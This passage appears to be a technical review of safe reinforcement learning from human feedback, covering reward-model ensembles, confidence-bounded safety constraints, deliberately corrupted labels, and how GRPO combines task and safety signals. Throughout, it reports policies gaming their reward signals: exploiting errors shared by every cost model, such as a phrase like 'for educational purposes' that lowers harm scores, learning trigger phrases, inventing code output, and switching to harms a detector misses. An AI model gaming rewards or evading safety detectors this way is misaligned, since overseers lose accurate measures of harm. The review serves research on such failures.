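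*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) are early work on the reward half of this formula. Both used ensembles to penalize uncertain rewards during training, according to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026). The cost half is the same idea as the upper bound from an ensemble of cost critics in simulated control tasks. The language-model experiments of Banerjee and Fang and their colleagues adjusted only rewards, so they don't test the cost half.

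Banerjee and colleagues instead multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its scores across the heads, so the policy could move further from its starting point where the heads agreed. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 without it, and scored all of them with a larger reward model. Of the ordinary policies, 29% ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance-scaled penalty. The average score was 0.31 for the ordinary policies and 0.34 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

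Fang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from each predicted reward when choosing the best of several responses. The chosen responses scored higher on a separate reward model when the multiple was larger. But predicting a variance did not protect policies during training. Policies trained with the model without anchors soon got worse by exploiting its errors, while those trained with anchors remained stable.

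### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement is useful only if it is larger where the scores are wrong. Formenti and colleagues tested this with five preference models, which predict the probability that one response is better than another. They trained the models on separate sets of prompts, used a language model to supply the correct answers, and tested the ensemble on 37,614 new comparisons. The ensemble was 92.0% accurate on the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least and 59.4% accurate on the tenth where they disagreed most.

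The ensemble was wrong more often when its models disagreed, but most of its errors fell outside the comparisons with the most disagreement. It was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons and on 40.6% of the tenth with the most disagreement, but that tenth contained only about 17% of all the errors. Even where the models agreed most closely, the ensemble was wrong 8% of the time.

All the models may share some of these errors, and a penalty for disagreement has no effect on those. In the example of A and B, suppose A is harmful, with a true cost of 3, but contains the words "for educational purposes". All four cost models have learned to associate those words with safety, and each gives A a cost of −3. The standard deviation is now zero, so the safety margin disappears whatever the value of k, and A's adjusted score rises to 8.5.

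Models are likely to share errors whenever they have something in common. Models trained on the same labels can all learn the annotators' mistakes, and models that start from the same pretrained network may overlook the same distinctions. The five models of Formenti and colleagues had separate prompts, but the same language model labeled all of them and supplied the correct answers for the test, so any mistakes in its judgment would not have shown up as errors.

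Training can make the models' shared errors more common. A penalty for disagreement moves the policy toward responses on which the models agree. If they agree on a score that is too favorable, the policy can get that score without a penalty. The variance-weighted KL penalty has the same weakness because it constrains the policy least where the heads agree.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gives less weight to rewards in simulated control tasks when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when annotators do. Singha explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some quantity that grows with both kinds of disagreement. But if all the estimates and annotators share a large error, both kinds of disagreement can be close to zero. The assumption then either fails or allows errors so large that it gives no protection.

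Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, and almost no safety violations with 10% to 30% random noise in the annotations. The annotators were simulated. This noise makes annotators disagree, so the method can detect it, but the result doesn't show how the method would handle a mistake shared by all annotators.

Formenti and colleagues use disagreement to find comparisons that need human labels. They train one language model to write responses that are hard to dispute, and another to answer with alternatives on which the preference models disagree. The share of comparisons that the preference models judged wrongly and with high disagreement rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. Labeling more of these comparisons could correct errors that a penalty would only avoid, but the researchers did not retrain the preference models to check. About half of the errors in the trained models' comparisons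 fell below the threshold for high disagreement, so this method would not have selected them for human labeling.

### Requiring safety with a stated confidence

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different source of uncertainty, the limited number of responses used to estimate the average cost. The method sets aside some prompts for a final test. While training on the others, it keeps the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation under the limit. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the test prompts, and returns no model if the bound exceeds the limit.

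Suppose the limit is 0 and the test responses have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 responses, the upper bound at 90% confidence is −0.10, so the policy passes. With 400, the bound is 0.12, so the policy fails even though its measured average is the same. Under the method's statistical assumptions, the chance of approving a policy whose true average score is over the limit is at most 10%.

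In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the promised maximum failure rate of 10%, but even a method that failed 9.5% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all 30 trials. GPT-4 also compared a larger model trained with the method to a Safe RLHF model on 100 prompts. It rated the larger model's response more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, with the rest tied.

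This method has only one cost model, so its standard deviation measures how much costs vary between responses, not how much cost models disagree. Suppose the measured average cost is −0.2, but 20% of the test responses are harmful and contain a misleading phrase that causes the model to score them −3 when their true cost is 3. The true average is then 1.0. A larger test would bring the upper bound closer to −0.2 and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

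Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and left out the safe-or-unsafe labels, so a score of zero doesn't mark the boundary between harmless and harmful. Their guarantee therefore applies to a limit whose relation to real harm is unknown. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

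An average cost can hide a few very harmful responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. Under *first-order stochastic dominance*, the new policy's cost at each percentile, such as the median or the 99th, can't exceed the reference policy's cost at that percentile.

Strict dominance compares two policies using scores from the same cost model, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the result the same. It therefore avoids one weakness of a cost model trained only on comparisons, which is that its scores have no meaningful zero.

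The training objective is looser than strict dominance. It measures how far the new policy's cost is below the reference's at each rank, counts any increase as zero, and requires the average to reach a chosen minimum. Suppose the reference policy has costs of −2, 0, 2 and 4 in the four quarters of its distribution, and the new policy has −6, −4, −2 and 9. The improvements are 4, 4, 4 and 0, so the new policy would meet a required average of 3 even though the cost in its worst quarter rose from 4 to 9. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value doesn't prove dominance, and they propose giving more weight to the highest costs. With all the weight on the worst quarter, the new policy would fail.

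They report that the method produced more harmless responses than Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark unlike the training data, and was competitive in helpfulness. But a policy can satisfy even strict dominance when the cost model is wrong. If adding a phrase lowers any response's cost score by 6 points without making the response safer, a policy that adds the phrase to every response improves at every rank.

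*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method with the same dependence. The method leaves the language model unchanged and chooses among several of its responses by the reward minus λ times the cost. It sets λ using a small sample of prompts, so that the average cost meets the limit. The paper's analysis takes the reward and cost models as given, and the limit applies only to the cost model's scores.

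Detecting a wrong cost model requires evidence from outside it. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues collected new human labels on the latest policy's responses in each round, searched for prompts that provoked harm, and trained new reward and cost models. The final violation rate of 2.45% also came from human labels. Labeling a random sample of responses can expose errors that all the cost models share, if the human reviewers don't make them too. The sample has to be large when harm is rare. At a violation rate of 1%, reviewers need to read about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

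## Language models trained on deliberately corrupted labels

For most responses, developers have no independent evidence of whether a label or score is right. Some researchers therefore start with a signal they know is right and corrupt it on purpose. They choose a task that a program can grade, flip some of the grades, train one model on the flipped grades and another on the correct ones, and test both with the correct grader. Because they introduced the errors, they know how many grades are wrong and which ones.

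Most of these experiments use mathematics or code. Rewarding a wrong answer is like failing to flag a harmful response, and rejecting a right answer is like flagging a harmless one.

### Flipping labels at random

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs, using GRPO with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They tested whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Training took 1,410 steps on about 10,000 problems. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

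| J | Bad programs rewarded (m) | Good programs rejected (f) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction of change depended on the sign of J, as the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts. With J at 0.7, the model made 73% of the gain it made with correct grades. With J at 0.3, it made 40% or 23%, depending on the kind of error. At zero it barely changed, and at −0.1 it lost almost all its ability to write working programs. The loss was much faster than the theory predicts, since a J of −0.1 should change the model at least three times more slowly than a J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses. The training software gave a score of zero to any response that exceeded the length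 limit, which would have lowered J further.

At the same J of 0.3, rewarding bad programs did more damage than rejecting good ones, but the gap was 1.4 points, or about eight problems out of 594. In theory, rejecting good responses does more damage when bad responses are rare.

The experiment leaves open whether noise only slows learning. Every model with a positive J improved throughout training, but training ended before the noisy runs caught up or leveled off.

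Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report much greater tolerance of noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed all the grades for a random share of them. With grades reversed for 40% of the problems (J = 0.2), the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a best of 72.02%. This was 95% of the gain from training on correct grades, which produced a best score of 75.85%. With grades reversed for 50% of the problems (J = 0), training failed.

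Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, did worse even with correct grades. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when 30% of the grades were wrong, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. In another set of experiments they review, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn within a normal training budget.

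The effect of label errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single responses. Lv and colleagues flipped the grades of all responses to a question because they expected single flips only to slow training. But Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye in which flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of single responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. GRPO's comparison of responses within a group may explain the difference. When all responses in a group have the same grade, flipping every grade leaves the advantages at zero, but flipping one makes them nonzero, so the group's entire training signal is wrong.

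This second case would be common when harm is rare. In the running example, 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, but a third of those contain at least one false alarm. False alarms alone therefore make about 31% of all groups active, roughly four times the share that contain a real violation.

### Why some models hardly need correct labels

Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 stock reasoning phrases, such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose to 70.21%, then fell as its responses became so long that they hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning the model had already learned.

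Memorized test problems may explain part of the result. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards clearly improved its performance, but random or incorrect rewards led to little or no stable improvement. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly reports that random rewards could help a model on tasks it was already suited to, but not on difficult logic problems.

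Wrong labels can also match the mistakes a model already makes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. Qwen models still generalized to new problems when almost all the labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. In a similar experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

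A small drop in performance from noisy labels can mean that the model was learning very little from the labels. Such results offer little reassurance to a developer who needs the model to learn a safety rule from the labels that it doesn't already follow.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with systematic ones on the same task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps with four responses per question. The table gives each model's accuracy on new problems.

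| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| rewards half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| rewards wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| rewards any response with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
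| rewards any response with a certain programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5. When the grader rejected a format, scores barely fell because the models learned to avoid that format. The last three errors did far more damage. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every response received a reward by about step 50. The responses within most groups then had identical rewards, so learning stalled.

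The two wording errors had different effects because the models learned more than the words. Responses with the polite opening still contained mostly correct reasoning, so accuracy leveled off too low but didn't collapse. With the programming term, the models began to write code and invent its output. Training reinforced this habit, and accuracy fell below its starting level of about 20%.

To predict which errors are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*. It is the average advantage, according to the correct grader, of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these responses tend to be better than the others. They then trained one model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a grader that rewarded any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

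| Responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase that appeared with bad answers caused a collapse, but a rarer one did no harm because the model learned to answer correctly before it learned to use the phrase. Phrases that appeared with good answers spread whether they were common or rare, and accuracy leveled off. An error can therefore matter even if few responses trigger it at first.

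A grader with a lower initial error rate could even produce worse models. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. The new grader made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it were worse, apparently because it pushed them to estimate consistently too high or too low.

Training also depended on how reliably the programming term earned a reward. When it did so only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the term, and training was almost normal. Relying on the term would then have earned about 0.5 per response, less than the roughly 0.9 a model could earn by solving the problems.

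Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. With one real language-model judge, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. With another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But policies don't exploit every systematic error. Incomplete code tests inflated one policy's training reward by 8.4 points without lowering its accuracy on new problems, and the share of outputs wrongly rewarded didn't grow over 800 steps.

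The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Only seven tested a defense against exploitable errors during training. In one of these, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a correct one at regular intervals. When they did this every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required the correct grader every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, so the faulty grader approved every answer and only the correct one still provided a training signal.

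### Consistent misses and random misses

Suppose two safety detectors each miss 30% of harmful responses before policy training. The first misses each harmful response with 30% probability. The second always misses one kind of harm, which accounts for 30% of harmful responses, and catches everything else.

If a harmful response earns 1 more unit of reward than a safe one, the first detector imposes an average penalty of 0.7λ, so any λ above 1.43 makes harmful responses score worse on average than safe ones. With the second detector, a λ above 1 deters the harms it catches, but the kind it misses is never penalized, whatever the value of λ. The policy can switch to that kind, so m rises toward 1 while measured harm falls toward zero. A detector that consistently misses one kind of harm can therefore be worse than one that misses more harm at random.

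The arithmetic experiments support this reading but probably exaggerate the pressure to exploit an error. Those models got most answers wrong at first, so using a trigger brought a large, immediate gain. A chatbot that breaks a rule in 1% of its responses usually has a cost of zero already, so evading the detector usually lowers the cost only by avoiding false alarms. The pressure to evade it must therefore come from the reward, which makes the detector's blind spots most dangerous for harms that make a response seem more useful or pleasing.

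Consistent false alarms affect the policy differently. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English, and both then improved at arithmetic. Avoiding a format or a language may be harmless, but avoiding a subject is not. For example, a chatbot whose detector flagged every mention of medication could lower its penalty by refusing to discuss medicine.

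### Correcting the loss for unequal error rates

If the error rates m and f are known, a developer can correct for them when training the model that scores responses. Pan and colleagues do this in CleanRM, a method they released in October 2026 and tested partly on safety data. Their correction allows m and f to differ from each other and to vary between responses.

Let ℓ₁ be the training loss for a response if its true label is "harmful", and ℓ₀ the loss if its true label is "safe". The developer sees only the noisy label and needs two replacement losses, L₁ for the label "harmful" and L₀ for "safe", that give the right loss on average. A truly harmful response gets the label "harmful" with probability 1 − m, and a truly safe one gets it with probability f. The replacements must therefore satisfy

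(1 − m) L₁ + m L₀ = ℓ₁

f L₁ + (1 − f) L₀ = ℓ₀

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − f and the second by m, then subtracting, removes L₀. The factor left in front of L₁ is (1 − m)(1 − f) − mf, which simplifies to 1 − m − f, or J. The same steps give L₀, so

L₁ = ((1 − f) ℓ₁ − m ℓ₀) / J

L₀ = ((1 − m) ℓ₀ − f ℓ₁) / J

Suppose the scoring model gives a response an 80% chance of being harmful. With the usual logarithmic loss, ℓ₁ is 0.22 and ℓ₀ is 1.61. For the running example's detector, L₁ is −0.42 and L₀ is 1.72. If the response is truly harmful, the average is 0.7 × (−0.42) + 0.3 × 1.72, or 0.22, which equals ℓ₁. The negative loss for the label "harmful" offsets the high loss when the detector calls a harmful response safe.

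The correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero. Subtracting the two formulas gives

L₁ − L₀ = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) / J

so one changed label shifts the loss by 1/J times the normal amount. In the example, the shift is 2.1 when J is 0.65 and 13.9 when J is 0.1. The average is still right, but the variance from label errors grows roughly as 1/J², as it does for the Rogan–Gladen estimate of a violation rate. At J = 0, harmful and safe responses are equally likely to get each label. The left sides of the two equations are then identical, and no correction exists.

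Small mistakes in estimating the error rates also matter more when J is small. If m and f are both 0.45, J is 0.1. A developer who estimates both at 0.475 will calculate a J of 0.05 and make the shift twice as large as it should be.

### Estimating the error rates from a few clean labels

CleanRM uses a small set of trusted labels, which could come from experts or repeated annotation. A network predicts m and f for each response in the larger, noisy set. The method then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each noisy label:

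estimated label = (noisy label − f) / J

where 1 means harmful and 0 means safe. In the running example, a "harmful" label becomes 1.46 and a "safe" label becomes −0.08. Neither value makes sense alone, but both kinds of response have the right average.

Training adjusts the predicted error rates until the estimated labels resemble the clean ones. It pairs the two sets using *optimal transport*, which finds the matching between two collections with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch is small when paired responses are similar and their labels agree. If a certain kind of response is labeled safe far more often in the noisy set than in the clean set, the network can reduce the mismatch by predicting a higher m for that kind.

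Matching overall rates isn't enough to identify both error rates. Suppose 40% of similar responses are harmful according to the clean labels, but only 31% have a noisy "harmful" label. A detector that misses 30% of harmful responses and falsely flags 5% of safe ones would produce that figure, but so would one that misses 22.5% and has no false alarms. Pan and colleagues prove that CleanRM can recover both rates, assuming the estimated labels align with the clean ones separately for harmful and safe responses. Without this alignment, the predicted rates can be wrong.

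At a violation rate of 1%, 1,000 clean labels would include only about ten harmful responses, too few to estimate m for several kinds of harm. If a detector always misses one kind, m is 1 for those responses and J is zero or negative. The correction can't recover information that is missing from the noisy labels, so the model can learn about that harm only from the clean labels.

### Safety scores after the correction

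Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with human ratings of how severe each harm is. They converted the ratings to yes-or-no labels, which they treated as correct. They then kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest, with a chance of flipping that depended on the response. CleanRM's scores explained 80% of the variation in the clean test labels, compared with 65% for an uncorrected model. A version that used a single error rate for all responses reached 69%, which suggests most of the benefit came from letting the rates vary. But the researchers had built that variation into the errors, so the test favored methods that model it.

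The researchers then trained two policies on the resulting scores for 20 GRPO steps and tested them with prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. An AI judge labeled each response safe or unsafe, and higher scores mean safer behavior.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, uncorrected | Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | Llama-3.1-8B, uncorrected | Llama-3.1-8B, CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.696 |
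| FFT | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.399 | 0.582 |
| DAN | 0.595 | 0.750 | 0.463 | 0.575 |

The largest improvement was for Qwen3-8B on FFT, where the score was 79.5% higher than with uncorrected training. The absolute increase was 0.23, and the judge still rated about half of the responses unsafe. The best other method scored 0.443.

The judge's instructions count any refusal as safe, and the comparison covers only safety. A policy could improve its score by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so these results don't show whether the correction made the policies less helpful.

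### A clean reward with a corrupted cost

Most noise-injection studies, including those by Rad, Lv, Egashira and their colleagues, corrupt the main reward. Pan and colleagues corrupted safety labels, but they trained their policies on the safety score alone, without a task reward. None of these experiments trained a policy on a clean reward and a noisy safety signal together.

Chittepu and colleagues note that Safe RLHF trains its reward and cost models on separate labels, so researchers could use it to test the effects of corrupted labels. They could corrupt only the harm labels, only the helpfulness labels, both or neither, then compare the four resulting policies using correct labels for both harm and helpfulness. A single search, which may have missed relevant work, found no language-model experiment with a clean reward and a deliberately corrupted cost. The nearest match was CleanRM.

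When λ is adaptive and the reward favors harm, the theory predicts a different outcome for each type of error in the cost labels. Random misses should let true violations settle above the limit. Frequent false alarms should keep λ rising because the policy never appears to comply. If the labels consistently miss one kind of harm, that harm should rise well above the limit while the measured cost stays within it.

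## Language models trained on several rewards at once

Training a language model on both a task reward and a safety signal requires combining them into a single advantage for each response. With GRPO, the result depends on whether the algorithm adds the signals before or after normalizing. Many pipelines add them first and then normalize the sum within each group, so each signal's weight depends on how much it varies. A rare violation signal varies very little and therefore gets little weight.

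### How much a rare violation counts

Suppose a chatbot completes a task in half of its responses and breaks a safety rule in 1% of them, and every label is correct. The standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5, for the success signal and √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1, for the violation signal. If the developer gives both signals the same nominal weight and sums them before computing the advantage, the violation signal has about a fifth of the success signal's influence on it.

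*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In very large groups, if the signals are uncorrelated, the correlation between one signal and the final advantage is that signal's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Ignoring the sign, this gives 0.98 for success and 0.20 for violations. In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for readability and one for accuracy. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model paraphrased the English sentence instead of translating it, and the output scored 0.99 for readability.

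A fifth of the influence may be what the designer intended. If the nominal weights are equal, the designer has asked for one violation to cancel one success, and summing the rewards before normalizing does that. For a group of eight responses in which four succeed and one of those four also breaks the rule, the table compares the advantages from summing first with those from normalizing each signal before combining them.

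| Response | Sum first | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|
| success without a violation | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| success with a violation | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| failure without a violation | −0.77 | −0.62 |

Summing the rewards before normalizing them scores the harmful success like a harmless failure. Normalizing first ranks it well below a harmless failure, because dividing by the smaller spread increases the penalty for a violation. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing first does not exactly preserve the original penalized objective, but they recommend it because summing first causes problems when the multipliers adapt.

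### When one multiplier changes the others

Let σ_k be the standard deviation of signal k in a group and σ_S that of the weighted sum. Girgis and colleagues show that summing first gives signal k an effective weight of

λ_k σ_k / σ_S

Every multiplier affects σ_S, so changing one of them changes all the effective weights. Their theorem describes how the group's update, g, responds to the multiplier for cost k. Without the rule they add to keep the multipliers' total at 1, the response is

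∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k / σ_S + g · Cov(S, C_k) / σ_S²

where N_k is the part of the gradient that comes from cost k, and Cov(S, C_k) is the covariance between the weighted sum and that cost. The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against cost k. The second rescales the whole update, including the reward and every other constraint.

In the group of eight, raising λ from 1 to 4 raises the violation's effective weight from 0.68 to 1.08 and lowers the reward's from 1.03 to 0.41. Their ratio still changes by a factor of four, as intended. The distortion appears across groups, because each has its own σ_S. In a group without violations, only the reward varies, so its weight cancels when the algorithm divides by σ_S, and the reward acts at full strength even if its multiplier is close to zero. Likewise, in a group where all responses succeed or all fail, the cost acts at full strength however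 small λ is.

This would explain why summing first had opposite effects in two of their experiments. In the gridworld with lava and a battery, summing first kept both violation rates close to zero from early in training, although the multipliers stayed small. In a separate test with fixed weights, summing first almost eliminated contact with lava even when the weight on lava was only 0.01. When the rewards were normalized first, violations rose toward the 1% limits and the agent learned more consistently across five runs. The agent also reached the goal more often in the fixed-weight test when rewards were normalized first.

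In simulated driving, summing the rewards first enforced a constraint too weakly. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes, aiming for 99% compliance with each of three rules. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance stayed below the target while progress along the route kept increasing. The table gives results on real scenes, including an overall score from 0 to 1 that also covers comfort and other measures.

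| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 83.6% | 0.651 |
| constrained, sum first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 0.743 |
| constrained, normalize first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.6% | 0.774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 0.737 |

Normalizing first gave the best overall score, but neither of the first two rules reached its target. PPO-Lagrangian, which trains a critic, avoided more collisions and made less progress.

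The third experiment used grade-school math problems and rewarded short answers, with correctness and two formatting rules as constraints. Normalizing before summing, rather than after, raised correctness from 64.0% to 71.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 88.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also made the larger model's answers about twice as long, so summing first had favored brevity over correctness. Wrong answers were common in this task, so the experiment doesn't show how well the remedy works when violations are rare.

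### Other ways to normalize

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes each reward within its group before adding them, but it uses fixed weights in the sum. It then normalizes the total across the batch. The paper's main argument is that summing first, as GRPO does, loses information. If one of two responses beats the other on both rewards, GRPO gives the pair the same advantages as if that response had won on one reward and tied on the other. GDPO makes the gap between their advantages twice as large for a win on both.

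In tool calling, a model has to choose software functions and write their inputs in a fixed format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO for this task averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. On mathematics, GDPO generally produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO, with similar or better accuracy.

Adjusting the reward weights still gave poor control over answer length. Halving the weight on the reward for short answers changed the share of overlong answers to difficult competition problems by less than 1.5 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving that reward only for correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on these problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

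A developer could similarly give the task reward only to responses that a detector classifies as safe. But if the detector misses 30% of harms, a harmful answer to a borderline request would still receive 0.3 on average, while a refusal would receive nothing, so the policy would learn to answer. An all-or-nothing reward can also make learning harder. When Girgis and colleagues trained the driving model on a score that fell to zero after any serious violation, its overall score dropped from 0.651 to 0.612.

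*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) used a different remedy for another driving model. Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so the routes in them differed mainly in comfort and other minor qualities. GRPO enlarged these differences until they counted as much as a crash. The model's collision-avoidance score fell from 94.8 to 93.9 out of 100, even though the reward gave safety absolute priority. When *Plan-R1* instead subtracted each group's mean and divided by the same fixed constant for every group, the score rose to 97.3.

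In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, models trained without dividing by the group's spread never learned the required format and scored 0% on it. The sizes of the rewards may explain why this result differed from the one in the driving task. Without the division, each signal keeps the size its designer gave it. A violation in the driving task wiped out the whole reward, while in the tool-calling task correct formatting earned 1 point and the reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the division is also useful as an adaptive step size.

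### Groups in which nobody breaks the rule

Normalizing each signal first makes the signals comparable within a group, but it can't help in a group where one of them doesn't vary. A yes-or-no signal with rate p varies within a group of G responses with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. In groups of eight, that probability is 99.2% for the task with 50% success and 7.7% for the violation, so the success signal affects nearly 13 times as many groups. A similar imbalance arose in the PRISM control tasks, where policies neglected the one sparse reward.

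Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, measure the imbalance by adding up a signal's squared advantages over a batch, which they call its *advantage energy*. If the standard deviation uses the divisor G − 1, every active group contributes exactly G − 1 to this sum. With B groups, of which a share a is active, the energy is

B · a · (G − 1)

Multiplying a signal by a weight α multiplies its energy by α². For the violation signal to match the success signal, α² × 7.7% must equal 99.2%, so

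α = √(0.992 / 0.077) ≈ 3.6

Their method, density-aware reward aggregation (DARA), makes this correction. It recalculates α for every batch and, in the mathematics experiments, caps it at 5. In this example the cap takes effect once the violation rate falls below about 0.5%. At 0.1%, equal energy would require a weight of 11.

Zheng and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a signal's energy determines how much random fluctuation it adds to the update. Its average push depends on how many groups are active, so signals with equal energy can still differ in how much they influence what the policy learns, and a square-root correction only partly makes up for rarity. Like a larger λ, the weight can stop other signals from overwhelming the safety signal, but it adds no information about harm.

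A second version, DARA-Asym, applies the extra weight only to positive advantages. When one response in a group of eight breaks a rule, the seven safe responses have positive advantages, which together account for only an eighth of the group's energy. The violating response gets no extra penalty, so this version would do less to strengthen a rare safety signal.

In tool calling, the typical format score reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 training steps with the two versions of DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. By step 100 the results were close. The smaller model's average accuracy was 51.2% with the symmetric version of DARA and 50.4% with GDPO. Adding a third reward, for short reasoning, lowered GDPO's formatting score from 97.1% to 94.4% but hardly changed the symmetric version's.

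The mathematics experiments are more like safety training, because overlong answers become rare violations once the model has mostly learned to be brief. On a 4-billion-parameter model, GDPO and both versions of DARA reached 80% compliance at step 20. The two versions of DARA reached 99% at steps 59 and 66, and GDPO at step 111. Learning to comply faster could reduce accuracy. Halfway through training a 7-billion-parameter model, the symmetric version of DARA had 1.1% overlong answers and 56.0% accuracy, while GDPO had 6.8% and 57.5%. DARA-Asym did better than GDPO on both measures, with 3.7% overlong answers and 58.3% accuracy.

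### Weighting by spread

Other methods give more weight to signals with a larger standard deviation, treating them as more informative. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward and then weights it by its standard deviation within the group, so that noisy, low-variance objectives count for less. Multiplying by the standard deviation undoes the normalization, so the rewards return to the relative weights they had when summed first. The only remaining difference is that DVAO divides by the sum of the weighted standard deviations instead of the standard deviation of the sum, which keeps the advantages smaller. The signal for a rare violation has low variance because the violation is rare, whether or not the signal is noisy.

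Jiang and colleagues report that DVAO outperformed GDPO on mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 25.8% before training, 42.2% after training with DVAO, and 13.4% after training with GDPO. But a version of GDPO that left out only the batch normalization reached 38.8%, and GDPO didn't collapse in experiments by Liu and colleagues or by Zheng and colleagues. The collapse therefore probably came from the training settings rather than from normalizing each reward separately.

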